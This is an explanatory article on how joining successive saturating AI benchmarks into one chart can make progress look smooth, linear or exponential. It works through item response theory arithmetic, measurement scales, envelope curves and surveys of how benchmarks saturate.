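# How a succession of saturating benchmarks can make AI progress look smooth and exponential

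## What benchmarks, saturation and a stacked trend are

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions, mathematics problems, software bugs or visual puzzles, with a scoring rule. The score is usually the percentage of tasks that a model gets right. Researchers use benchmarks to rank models and follow progress. Because the best models improve quickly, a benchmark that was hard at its launch often becomes easy within a few years, and researchers replace it with a harder one. A chart of a decade of AI progress therefore has to join the scores of several benchmarks, each of which covers only part of the period. The resulting line is a stacked trend. Such lines often look smooth, and people read them as a steady or even exponential rise in what AI systems can do. Part of that rise does come from better models, but part of it may come from how hard people choose to make each new benchmark.

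### Floor, ceiling and S-curve

Few benchmarks use the whole range from 0% to 100%. On a multiple-choice test with four options, blind guessing earns about 25%, which is the test's floor. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest scores 62.5% on average, so its raw score overstates how much it knows. When a model has to write out its own answer, the floor is close to zero.

The ceiling is usually a little below 100%, because test writers make mistakes. Some questions are ambiguous, and some have the wrong answer in the key. If the key is wrong on 5% of the questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. A score of 98% would be suspicious, since the model must have given some of the same wrong answers as the key, perhaps because the key was in its training data. Many charts also draw the human score as a horizontal line, but it is not the ceiling, and models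 can score above it.

Between floor and ceiling, scores tend to follow an S-curve, rising slowly, then fast, then flattening (statisticians usually model this with the logistic function). This happens because the questions on a test differ in difficulty. Weak models get only the easiest ones right. Scores then rise quickly over a few generations, as models' ability passes through the range of difficulty where most of the questions lie. After that, only the hardest questions and the faulty ones remain, so scores level off.

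The designer's choice of questions affects how steep the middle part is. If a thousand questions are nearly equal in difficulty, a small gain in ability takes the score from near the minimum to near the maximum. When the difficulty varies widely, the score rises gradually, but few questions test any particular level of ability, so the measurement at each level is noisy. The same improvement in a model can therefore raise its score sharply on one test and only slightly on another.

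A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Suppose two models score 93% and 94% on a test of 500 questions. The gap is five questions, or one percentage point, which is about the standard error of each score due to chance in the choice of questions. One model may be far more capable than the other without the test showing it.

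GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), launched in 2018, is a set of nine English-language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, with a single average score. In *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023), Douwe Kiela and colleagues at the company Contextual AI count a benchmark as saturated when the best systems begin to surpass human performance. A test on which people make errors therefore saturates before systems reach a perfect score. Systems saturated GLUE within a year, and they saturated its replacement, SuperGLUE, which was meant to last longer, even faster. Researchers then turned to much harder tests, but by 2023 some of those were nearly saturated too. Kiela and colleagues describe HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage, as basically solved.

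### Three ways of joining benchmarks

The simplest method is to lay the curves over one another on a single chart. Kiela and colleagues had published such a chart in 2021 to accompany Dynabench, a platform for benchmarks that people keep renewing, and in 2023 they redrew it with newer language tests. To fit different tests onto one axis they rescaled every score X as

(X − Human) / |Start − Human|

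where Start is the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark. Every curve begins at −1 and reaches 0 when a model matches people. Take a test on which the first models scored 60% and people score 90%. A model with 75% then sits at −0.5. Had the paper's authors tried only feeble models, with a best score of 30%, the same 75% would sit at −0.25. The height of a point thus depends on how hard somebody tried at the launch, as well as on the model.

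Scientists and publications, including the journal *Science*, have used the 2021 chart as a quick way to show accelerating progress, because its later curves climb more steeply than its earlier ones. But several things affect the steepness. After OpenAI's GPT-3, researchers began testing models with few or no worked examples, and they built harder tests in the same period. Contextual AI links these changes to a slight flattening of the curves. A reader of the chart cannot distinguish the effects of these changes in testing from a change in the models' rate of progress.

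A second method is to average the percentages from several benchmarks into an index and replace benchmarks as they saturate. An example with invented numbers shows the problem with this. Three models, A, B and C, appear a year apart, and an index averages their scores on three benchmarks. The publisher then replaces the oldest benchmark, which has saturated, with a new one and scores all three models again.

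| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest benchmark | 80 | 95 | 97 |
| Middle benchmark | 60 | 85 | 90 |
| Hard benchmark | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| New benchmark | 2 | 4 | 40 |
| Index with the oldest benchmark | 53.3 | 70.0 | 82.3 |
| Index with the new benchmark in its place | 27.3 | 39.7 | 63.3 |

The yearly gain falls from 16.7 points to 12.3 in the old index but rises from 12.3 to 23.7 in the new one, even though the models are the same. A commentator using the old index could report a slowdown, while one using the new index could report that progress has nearly doubled.

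The most careful method estimates a common ability scale using item response theory, a statistical method that educational testers use to compare pupils who sat different exams. The analyst assumes that each model has a single number, its ability, and that each benchmark has a difficulty (the ability at which a model would score 50%) and a slope (how fast the score rises with ability). A program then looks for the values that best reproduce all the recorded scores. The research institute Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index along these lines.

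Unlike averaging, this method includes an estimate of how much harder the new test is. The quality of that estimate depends on the models tested on both the old benchmark and the new one. If every old model scores at the floor of the new test and every new model scores at the ceiling of the old one, the analyst learns that the new test is harder, but very little about how much harder.

### Why the shape of a trend needs an interval scale

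People describe stacked trends as linear, exponential or accelerating, but whether those words mean anything depends on the kind of scale behind the numbers. The usual classification of scales goes back to the psychophysicist S. S. Stevens in 1946, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* illustrates it with minerals and thermometers. The Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, is an ordinal scale. A mineral rated 9 is harder than one rated 8, but the step from 8 to 9 need not equal the step from 9 to 10. Any other numbers in the same order would rank the minerals equally well. Celsius is an interval scale, on which equal steps mean equal amounts. It can be converted to Fahrenheit because multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 keeps equal steps equal. For example, 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius become 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit.

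Suppose three models, released in successive years, score 20, 40 and 60 on a test. The scores rise by the same amount each year. But if the scale is ordinal, meaning that the scores show only how the models rank, we could equally use their squares (400, 1,600 and 3,600), which rise by a larger amount each year, or their square roots (about 4.5, 6.3 and 7.7), which rise by a smaller amount. All three versions rank the models the same way, so the scale gives no reason to call the progress linear rather than accelerating or slowing.

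Calling a trend "exponential" requires slightly more of its scale. An interval scale can support the claim that the gains are doubling, but the claim that the quantity itself is doubling also needs a true zero, as on the Kelvin scale or a ruler. For example, temperatures of 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius double each time. In Fahrenheit they are 50, 68 and 104, which do not double, although the steps between them still do, from 18 to 36.

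*S. S. Stevens Revisited*, a note that reprints Stevens's 1959 classification of measurement scales, has raw test scores in the ordinal row, beside the hardness of minerals. Standard scores, which testers obtain by rescaling raw ones, are in the interval row with a question mark after them. The arithmetic mean first appears in the interval row, and the median is the only average in the ordinal row. On Stevens's view, an index that averages raw percentages assumes that they form an interval scale, which would need to be shown.

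Equal gains in a benchmark score need not be equal gains in capability, because the designer chose how many problems to put at each level of difficulty. A percentage does count the problems solved on a particular test, and Stevens treated counts as the firmest kind of scale. On a test of 500 problems, 60% is exactly 300, and the step from 300 to 350 equals the step from 350 to 400. But fifty extra solutions may come from a broad advance, or from one trick that solves fifty similar problems. Sometimes it is unclear even which of two models is more capable, as when one does better on the easy part of a test and the other on the hard part.

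### The envelope curve

Technology forecasters faced a similar problem long before AI benchmarks existed, and dealt with it by drawing an envelope curve. François Hetman describes the method in a survey of forecasting techniques for a NATO research group (Hetman, in *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, 1977). The forecaster plots the S-curve of each successive technology that serves the same function and draws one line that touches them all. Hetman's example is speed, with curves running from trains and cars through aircraft to rockets. Each curve flattens out, but the next technology takes over before the last one reaches its limit, so the envelope keeps rising. On a logarithmic axis the envelope is often a straight line, which means exponential growth.

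The best example is the Livingston curve, which plots the energy of particle accelerators since about 1930. Each type of machine rose fast, levelled off and gave way to a new type (Tigner, 1981, *Accelerator R/D in the U.S. High Energy Physics Program*). Over fifty years, the energies available to experimenters grew ten-million-fold. M. Stanley Livingston, for whom the curve is named, found the envelope of these successive rises "remarkably close to a straight line" on a logarithmic axis, with a tenfold gain every six years (quoted by the blogger beamjockey in *A New Dot on the Livingston Curve*). *New Particle Accleration Techniques* (Sessler, 1988) stresses that only the envelope is exponential, not the growth of any single technique.

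A Livingston chart and a chart of overlaid benchmarks look much alike, but their vertical axes differ. Every accelerator has an energy in electronvolts, and where two designs are hard to compare, physicists can convert between them. Early machines fired particles at a stationary target, which wastes most of the energy, while colliders smash two beams together. *Accelerators and detectors* (Panofsky and Breidenbach, 1999) gives the formula that relates the two, and chart-makers use it to plot each collider at the beam energy a stationary-target machine would need for the same collision. The Large Hadron Collider, designed for two beams of 7 trillion electronvolts each, is plotted at about 100,000 trillion electronvolts. The magazine Symmetry left the explanation of this unit out of its *Livingston plot* and had to print a correction.

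A common unit still leaves some choices. At high energies the stationary-target figure grows with the square of the collision energy, so if the stationary-target figure rises tenfold every six years, the collision energy rises tenfold every twelve. Proton colliders also need a rough discount, by a factor of about six, because a proton shares its energy among its constituents. But the electronvolt stays the same from one machine to the next, the conversion formula is public, and a trend that is straight on a logarithmic axis in one measure is also straight in the other. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* could therefore fit a single exponential to the data and look for machines that ran far ahead of it.

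A language test, a set of olympiad problems and a collection of software faults have no common unit equivalent to the electronvolt. Some researchers try to supply one from outside the benchmarks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, expresses the difficulty of tasks by the time skilled people need for them. For most benchmarks, the only link between one scale and the next is the models that have been tested on both.

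Even with a proper unit, an envelope does not guarantee that a trend will continue. Hetman expected envelopes to flatten into S-curves in the long run, and he noticed that the literature had repeated the same examples for a decade. In *Turning Point* (2006), Ayres, who had defended the method earlier, gives inertia as the reason for expecting past economic growth to continue. Inertia is a reasonable basis for a forecast, but it explains little about why growth would continue.

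### Two readings of the line

A smooth stacked trend can mean that capability has grown smoothly. Benchmarks would then be like accelerator types, each covering part of the rise, and the overall curve would reflect the models' progress. Alternatively, the smoothness may come from the benchmark designers, who write each new test around what the best current models cannot do. This makes the test's difficulty relative to the frontier, so each new curve starts low and has room to rise, however fast the models are improving. Contextual AI describes this practice with approval, saying that the whole community tests each model on its release and that new benchmarks grow out of the failures people find.

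A long series of saturated benchmarks is good evidence that models really improved, because without improvement a benchmark could saturate only through leaked answers. But how large and steady the gains look depends on how far apart in difficulty the successive tests are. With the same models, a test set just beyond the abilities of the best ones will saturate soon, while a test set far beyond them may take years.

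## The arithmetic of joining S-curves end to end

Item response theory describes each benchmark by an S-shaped curve with a short equation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, whose method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, write it as

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α (alpha) is the benchmark's slope. σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When C = D, the bracket is zero and the model scores 50%, which is how the difficulty is defined. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model scores 73% when its ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% at two units and 95% at three. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, it scores 88% at one unit.

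To get from a score back to an ability, we run the function in reverse. First we turn the score p into odds, p/(1 − p), so that 80% becomes 4 to 1. Then we take the natural logarithm of the odds, which gives the logit. The logit of 50% is 0, that of 80% is 1.39 and that of 90% is 2.20, while 10% has a logit of −2.20. The equation becomes

C = D + logit(score)/α

Going from 10% to 90% therefore takes 4.39/α units of ability on a benchmark with slope α, or 4.39 units when the slope is 1. Outside that range the score changes slowly. At a slope of 1, going from 90% to 99% takes another 2.40 units, more than half of what the previous 80 points took.

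Slopes differ a lot between real benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual tasks, with the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on Epoch's index, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. If the best models gained ten points a year, that rise would take about three and a half years on WeirdML and about sixteen months on ARC-AGI.

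The units are arbitrary. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty changes no expected score, because the equation uses only the difference between the two. Doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving all slopes also leaves expected scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving one benchmark, a 2019 language test called WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-5 has an ability of 2.65. Epoch now sets GPT-5 at 150, and both numbers are meaningful only in comparison with other models' abilities.

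### Five benchmarks without a bridge

Suppose five benchmarks follow one another. On each, the best models go from 10% to 90% in 18 months, and on the day they reach 90% they score 10% on the next. A chart-maker who doesn't know the benchmarks' slopes assumes that all five are equally wide, with a slope of 1, and joins them end to end. Each benchmark adds 4.39 units in 18 months, so the chart shows a straight line that rises by 2.93 units a year for seven and a half years.

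The line would look almost as straight if the chart-maker stacked raw percentages instead of logits. If ability rises steadily, the score on each benchmark follows an S-curve, but between 10% and 90% that curve stays within five points of a straight line. Five of these climbs stacked end to end rise 400 points, so deviations of five points are hard to see.

The table gives the true gains in two cases where the benchmarks are not equally wide. In one, each benchmark is steeper than the last and so covers a narrower range of ability. In the other, each covers a wider range than the last.

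| Benchmark | Ever steeper: slope | Units gained | Units a year | Ever wider: slope | Units gained | Units a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 4.39 | 2.93 | 1 | 4.39 | 2.93 |
| Second | 1.25 | 3.52 | 2.34 | 0.8 | 5.49 | 3.66 |
| Third | 1.6 | 2.75 | 1.83 | 0.625 | 7.03 | 4.69 |
| Fourth | 2 | 2.20 | 1.46 | 0.5 | 8.79 | 5.86 |
| Fifth | 2.5 | 1.76 | 1.17 | 0.4 | 10.99 | 7.32 |

If each benchmark is steeper than the last, progress has slowed by 60%, from 2.93 units a year to 1.17, but if each is wider, progress has become two and a half times as fast. The chart shows the same straight line in both cases because the scores and their dates are the same.

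Steeper benchmarks can also mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose that models gain a steady 2.93 units a year, and that the slopes again rise from 1 to 2.5. Scores then take 18 months to go from 10% to 90% on the first benchmark, about 14 on the second, 11 on the third, 9 on the fourth and 7 on the fifth. Anyone who judges progress by how quickly benchmarks saturate will conclude that it has sped up by a factor of two and a half, although the models have improved at a constant rate. Ho and colleagues warn that several saturations in quick succession can be misleading when nobody knows the benchmarks' slopes or relative difficulty.

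There is some reason to expect slopes to change when the kind of benchmark changes. Suppose a task has ten steps that must all succeed. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 35% of the time, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it 60% of the time. A 5-point gain on each step thus produces a 25-point gain on the task, and in logits the gain on the task is about 1.4 times the gain on a step. If designers move from short questions to long tasks whose steps are about as hard as the old questions, the new benchmarks will tend to be steeper.

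Overlap between successive benchmarks causes another error. Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 1 and a climb that runs from 10% to 90%, and the new one reaches 10% when the old one is at 70%. The two climbs then overlap by 1.35 units. A chart that stacks the full second climb on the full first one shows a rise of 8.79 units instead of the true 7.44, which overstates progress by 18%. If every new benchmark overlaps the last by the same amount, the overstatement recurs at every join, and the line stays straight but is too steep.

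### What two shared models reveal

Correcting these errors requires at least two models with scores on both benchmarks. If only one model has both scores, say 90% on the old test and 10% on the new, we know where the two curves meet but not how steep the new one is.

Suppose that model A scores 60% on the old test and model B scores 80%. On the new test they score 10% and 30%. The gap between them is 20 points on both tests, but the logits differ:

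- On the old test, A has a logit of 0.41 and B of 1.39, so the gap is 0.98.
- On the new test, A has a logit of −2.20 and B of −0.85, so the gap is 1.35.

The difference in ability between A and B is the same whichever test they take, so the new test must be 1.35/0.98 = 1.38 times as steep as the old one. If the old test has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0, the new one has a difficulty of 2.00. A climb from 10% to 90% covers 3.19 units of ability on the new test and 4.39 on the old one, so the second climb would be 27% smaller on a chart that accounted for the difference in slope.

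Educational testers do the same thing when they have analysed two exams separately. Each analysis has its own arbitrary zero and unit, so the testers need a function that converts one scale to the other. *Linking Item Response Model Parameters* (van der Linden and Barrett, 2015) describes the usual one, a stretch followed by a shift. Here the stretch is 0.98/1.35 = 0.73 and the shift is 2.00. Multiplying A's new-test value of −2.20 by 0.73 and adding 2.00 gives 0.41, its value on the old scale. B's value works out in the same way. A stretch and a shift can always match two models, so we need a third to test whether they are enough.

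The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the scores. If A had scored 12% on the new test instead of 10%, the gap in logits would be 1.14 and the new test would be only 1.17 times as steep as the old one. Even if each test has 500 questions and we treat every answer as an independent draw, the standard error of the ratio is about 20% of its value. A 95% interval runs from roughly 0.9 to 2.0, so we cannot be confident that the new test is steeper.

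Errors accumulate along a chain of benchmarks. To compare the fifth benchmark in the table with the first, we have to multiply four ratios, one for each join. If each ratio has an independent error of 20%, the product has an error of about 40%. In the ever-steeper case, the true ratio of the slopes is 2.5, which is a little over two standard errors from 1. So with two models on each bridge, we could only just detect that progress had slowed by 60%. A smaller slowdown, such as 25%, would be too small to detect. Using more models on each bridge helps, as does using models whose scores are further apart, as long as none is close to the floor or the ceiling.

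Models have specialities, which can bias the estimate even when the sample is large. Ho and colleagues find that, relative to their estimated ability, Anthropic's Claude models score higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. If the new test in the example is about programming and B is a programming specialist, an all-round model of the same ability might have scored 26% instead of B's 30%. The measured ratio would then be 1.38, when the correct one is 1.17. If all the recent models on a bridge are good at the same thing, adding more of them makes the estimate more precise but no more accurate.

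A bridge also covers only the range of ability where both tests give useful scores. We can use models A and B to see how the new benchmark behaves between 10% and 30%, but we have to assume a shape for the curve between 30% and 90%, where most of the new gains will appear.

### One curve for every benchmark

The figure of 1.38 depends on the logistic function as much as on the scores. Suppose we use a response curve that rises in a straight line from 0% to 100% and is flat on either side. Then equal gains in score mean equal gains in ability. A and B are 20 points apart on both tests, so the new test is as steep as the old one, rather than 38% steeper. If A had scored 12% on the new test instead of 10%, the new test would have been less steep than the old one.

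Ho and colleagues fitted both curves to their collection of scores and found little difference in how well they fit. The logistic curve explained 86.4% of the variation in scores and the clipped straight line 86.8%, and the two did about equally well on scores held back for testing. But on the logistic curve, going from 80% to 90% takes twice as large an increase in ability as going from 50% to 60%, while on the straight line both take the same increase.

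*Some Latent Trait Models* (Birnbaum, 1968) explains that the shape of the response curve for a single question is a matter of definition. Suppose three groups of pupils answer a question correctly 20%, 50% and 80% of the time. Those percentages only put the groups in order of ability, so the tester may call their abilities 1, 2 and 3, or 1, 2 and 10. The choice of numbers determines the shape of the curve.

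Once the first question has set the groups' abilities, the tester can't adjust them to make a second question logistic too. Suppose the tester has made the first question logistic with a slope of 1, which puts the groups at −1.39, 0 and 1.39. If the groups answer the second question correctly 10%, 30% and 60% of the time, its logits rise by 1.35 and then by 1.25 over two equal steps in ability, which is close to logistic. If they answer it correctly 10%, 30% and 90% of the time, the logits rise by 1.35 and then by 3.04, and no logistic curve passes through all three points. That all the questions share one family of curves is therefore an empirical claim that could be false.

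The spacing of an ability scale for AI models depends on this claim, with benchmarks in place of questions. If every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from a shift and a stretch, then scores on many overlapping benchmarks determine the distances between models, up to an arbitrary zero and unit. If each benchmark can have its own curve, as long as it rises with ability, the scores determine only the order of the models. *Extended Asymptotic Identifiability of Nonparametric Item Response Models* (2023) covers statistical models of this second kind, which have no fixed formula for the curve. It spreads ability evenly from 0 to 1 by convention, since any continuous trait can be converted to that scale. The shape of a trend on such a scale therefore depends on the conversion.

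Benchmarks as different as language puzzles, olympiad problems and software faults have no obvious reason to share one curve. Even small departures from a shared curve can matter a lot, as the five ever-steeper benchmarks show. Progress on them slowed by 60%, but if we gradually stretch the ability scale, more at the top than at the bottom, until every benchmark covers the same distance, progress becomes perfectly steady. Every model keeps the same scores, and only the numbers we use for ability change. The response curves are then no longer quite logistic. Each is slightly asymmetric, because the stretch is stronger at its upper end than at its lower end.

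Between the abilities that earn 10% and 90% on the third benchmark, the leaning curve differs from a logistic curve by at most about three points. The gap is widest halfway between those abilities, where the logistic curve gives 50% and the leaning curve gives about 53%. To call the slowdown real and the steady progress an illusion, we would have to know that benchmark curves are logistic to within about three points. Ho and colleagues' logistic fit typically misses by about ten points, judging by the mean squared error they report.

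In *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory*, Lord (1974) found that harder questions tended to have steeper curves in all six sets of test data he examined. He regarded this as a nuisance and removed it by transforming the ability scale. His result shows that a link between difficulty and slope can appear or disappear depending on the choice of scale. It does not tell us whether harder AI benchmarks have steeper curves, because he studied questions within exams.

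Economists who measure the effect of schools and teachers have the same problem when they compare the gains of classes that started at different levels. Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, accepts that item response theory is supposed to produce an interval scale but finds it hard to confirm that the necessary conditions hold. He adds that even where they do, the features of the data that make a test fit the theory may not be the ones we want a scale of achievement to represent. This second point may be the more serious one for AI. Even if every benchmark followed one logistic curve, so that equal steps in ability were equal steps in the log-odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, those steps might not be equal in anything we care about, such as usefulness at work.

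Some ability scales are still better than others. The logistic curve is simple, has a long record in testing, and treats the floor and the ceiling alike. A scale that put GPT-4 and GPT-5 very close together and two minor updates far apart would need response curves with strange kinks, which nobody has seen in the data. But we cannot rule out gentle stretches of the scale, which preserve the broad rise but can turn a slightly rising pace into a slightly falling one.

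### Linear ability and exponential odds

Even if we accept the logistic curve in full, we still have to choose what to plot. Because the logit is the logarithm of the odds, the equation can also be written as

odds of success = e^(α(C − D))

so that adding a fixed amount to ability multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. On a single benchmark, steady growth in ability and exponential growth in the odds are the same thing. The next table follows an invented model family on one benchmark with a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0, on which ability rises by 0.69 units a year.

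| Year | Ability | Odds of success | Score | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.20 | 0.11 | 10.0% | |
| 1 | −1.50 | 0.22 | 18.2% | 8.2 points |
| 2 | −0.81 | 0.44 | 30.8% | 12.6 points |
| 3 | −0.12 | 0.89 | 47.1% | 16.3 points |
| 4 | 0.58 | 1.78 | 64.0% | 16.9 points |
| 5 | 1.27 | 3.56 | 78.0% | 14.0 points |
| 6 | 1.96 | 7.11 | 87.7% | 9.7 points |

The ability column is linear and the odds column doubles every year. The score seems to accelerate until year 4 and then slow down. At the bottom of the range, the score nearly doubles each year, as the odds do. Near the top, the share of wrong answers nearly halves each year. Someone could report linear progress, exponential progress or a slowdown from the same six years of results, depending on which column they used.

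According to *The Five ‘S’s to Rasch Measurement*, one can switch between these two forms without changing anything of substance. In the Danish statistician Georg Rasch's version of the theory, all questions have the same slope, and a test-taker's ability can be a positive number whose ratio to the difficulty gives the odds of success. A test-taker with twice the ability has twice the odds on every question. The ordinary logistic ability is the logarithm of that number, as van der Linden and Barrett note. Doubling requires a true zero, the point at which the test-taker always fails, and only the exponential form has one.

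AI benchmarks have different slopes, so the odds of success grow at different speeds on each. A gain of one unit multiplies the odds by 2.7 on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and by 7.4 on one with a slope of 2. The odds grow exponentially on both, but they take twice as long to double on the first, so a doubling time measured on one benchmark doesn't describe the models in general.

The same ambiguity turns up in published measures. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues matched their ability estimates to METR's figures and obtained

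time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

This formula explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. On their scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, which looks linear. Under the formula, the same gain multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 each year, or doubles it about every four months, so progress looks exponential when the vertical axis is the time horizon.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* for its index calls the scale linear, in the sense that a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It also reports that, when the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. A 10-point jump therefore corresponds to a roughly fourfold increase, which might mean going from five minutes to twenty at one level and from five hours to twenty at a higher one. Whether those two gains are equally impressive is a value judgment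 that benchmark scores can't settle. Epoch cautions that other things people care about need not be linear in its index.

### A rising line still needs rising scores

Harder and harder tests cannot produce a rising line by themselves. Suppose that models stop improving on the day the fourth benchmark comes out, when the best of them score 10% on it. A year later, the expected score is still 10%. A fifth, harder benchmark would start lower and stay there too, so adding more tests would not keep the line from going flat.

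This holds for any response curve that rises with ability, logistic or not, because on a fixed test a higher expected score always means higher ability. Designers could raise scores with an easier benchmark, and a chart that joined raw percentages would then appear to show progress. But old models would also score higher on the easier test, so running one of them on it would reveal the difference in difficulty.

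Scores on a fixed test can rise without the model becoming more able. Besides leaked answers, Ho and colleagues mention the wording of the prompt, the software around the model and the computing power it may use for each question. To explain a long stacked trend, these factors would have to produce new gains on one benchmark after another. That is possible, but it is a separate objection from the one about how the curves are joined.

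Even if we don't know the slopes of the five benchmarks, we can bound the average pace as long as we are sure that every slope lies between 1 and 2.5. Each climb from 10% to 90% then adds between 1.76 and 4.39 units, and the five together add between 8.8 and 22. Over seven and a half years, that is an average of 1.17 to 2.93 units a year, so ability has certainly risen, and we know the average rate to within a factor of two and a half. It is much harder to tell whether the pace rose or fell, because the last climb could be anything from 60% slower than the first to two and a half times as fast, depending on the order of the slopes.

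Some facts about timing do not depend on how an ability scale is spaced. If the best score on an unsaturated benchmark does not change for a year, that is a plateau on every ability scale. If one company's models reach the level of another's nine months later, the lag is nine months whether we measure ability in logits, odds or hours. We can identify lags and plateaus from the order of the models and their dates alone, but to say that progress doubled, we also need a reason to believe that the steps on the scale before and after are the same size.

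## How benchmarks are launched, saturated and replaced

Each of the five benchmarks in the worked example started at 10% and took 18 months to reach 90%. If real benchmarks were that regular, a stacked trend could look smooth largely because of how people build tests. Researchers who examined the records of several thousand benchmarks found much less regularity.

### How scores rise on real benchmarks

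*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) is the widest survey. It covers 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision up to mid-2022, using data from Papers With Code, a website that collected benchmark results from published papers. Only about half of the benchmarks (1,935) had results from three or more points in time, so the rest had too little data to draw a curve.

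They then used a clustering program to sort the curves of record scores by shape, leaving out any curve with fewer than five entries or less than a year of history. This left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks. In 460 of them (43%), the best score kept rising fairly steadily. In 378 (35%), it came close to its final level early and then hardly moved. In the other 241 (22%), it stayed almost flat for a long time and then jumped.

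Ott and colleagues list three reasons a benchmark's record scores can stop rising: methods stop improving, researchers lose interest in the test, or scores reach the ceiling. The scores look the same in all three cases, so the survey shows how often progress stops but not why.

To compare tests that use different metrics, they divided each gain by the total gain between the first and last recorded results. This treats the total gain on every test as equal, whether the test covered a wide or narrow range of ability. The same assumption turned five unequal benchmarks into a straight line. Their maps can therefore show when gains came, but not how much ability those gains represent. In language tasks, large gains clustered around 2018 and 2019, while in computer vision the pattern varied from task to task.

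Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tested whether scores on individual benchmarks follow S-curves. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. For five of the benchmarks, he fitted a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve (a lopsided S) and a straight line to the best score to date at each point in time. He compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, with lower values being better.

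| Benchmark | Content | Logistic | Gompertz | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 |
| MMLU | multiple-choice exam in many subjects | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 |
| HumanEval | short programming tasks | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 |

The record scores clearly favour an S-curve only on GPQA Diamond, and they clearly favour a line on MATH. The margins on the other three benchmarks are small. The best-fitting S-curve for HumanEval levels off at 104%, a score no model can reach. These results don't refute the S-curve, because each benchmark has only seven to ten record scores and the S-shaped curves have four adjustable parameters. But they do mean that the S-shape is mostly an assumption about these tests, with little direct evidence from the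 record scores.

Scores also rose at very different speeds across the benchmarks. Krakauer fitted a straight trend of score against release date and found that scores rose by 9 percentage points a year on MMLU and 34 on MATH. A chart of MATH scores would show progress nearly four times as fast as a chart of MMLU scores.

### When a benchmark counts as saturated

Krakauer measures how informative a benchmark is by the spread of scores among models released at about the same time. As the best models approach the ceiling, the spread shrinks towards zero and the test stops separating them. He calls the changing set of useful tests a moving battery. This turnover leaves gaps in the data, and only 42% of the cells in his table of models and benchmarks have a score. MMLU has scores for 77% of the models, while SWE-bench Verified, a newer test based on real software faults, has them for 21%. Companies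 rarely report new models' scores on HellaSwag or WinoGrande, and tests such as GPQA did not exist when the early models came out. The missing scores are the ones needed to link old benchmarks to new ones.

Other researchers use a fixed threshold. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, gathered 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used in their announcements and reports, and called a benchmark saturated once any model had reached 80%. By that rule, 27 were saturated. Of the 25 that were not, 15 dated from 2025, eight from 2024, and the other two, both video tests, were older.

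Deveci and Ataman's counts support the claim that few benchmarks from before 2024 were still hard by mid-2025. They don't support the paper's broader conclusion that models had passed nearly all benchmarks from before 2025. Of the 52 benchmarks, 15 are unsaturated ones from 2025, so at most 37 are older. Ten of the older ones were still unsaturated, which is at least 27%.

A threshold of 80% is also a crude test of saturation. Models may be stuck at 80% on a test with many wrong answers in its key, while on a cleaner test there may still be useful differences between 80% and 95%. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, avoid a threshold by asking whether the scores of the best five models differ by more than chance. They take the gap between the best and the fifth-best score, divide it by the standard error of that gap to get a number R, and define

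saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Of the 60 text benchmarks they applied it to, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which they class as high or very high saturation, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

The figure of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate the noise. In their formula for the standard error, they replace the number of questions with its square root, so that a few enormous tests do not dominate the results. Suppose the best model scores 94% on a test of 1,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 90%. The square root of 1,000 is about 32, so the standard error of the gap is 6.8 points. The index is then 0.71, which counts as high saturation. With all 1,000 questions in the formula, the standard error would be 1.2 points and the index practically zero.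 When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full number of questions, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (the rank correlation is 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of the five saturation classes. We can therefore trust their ranking of benchmarks much more than their statement that nearly half are saturated.

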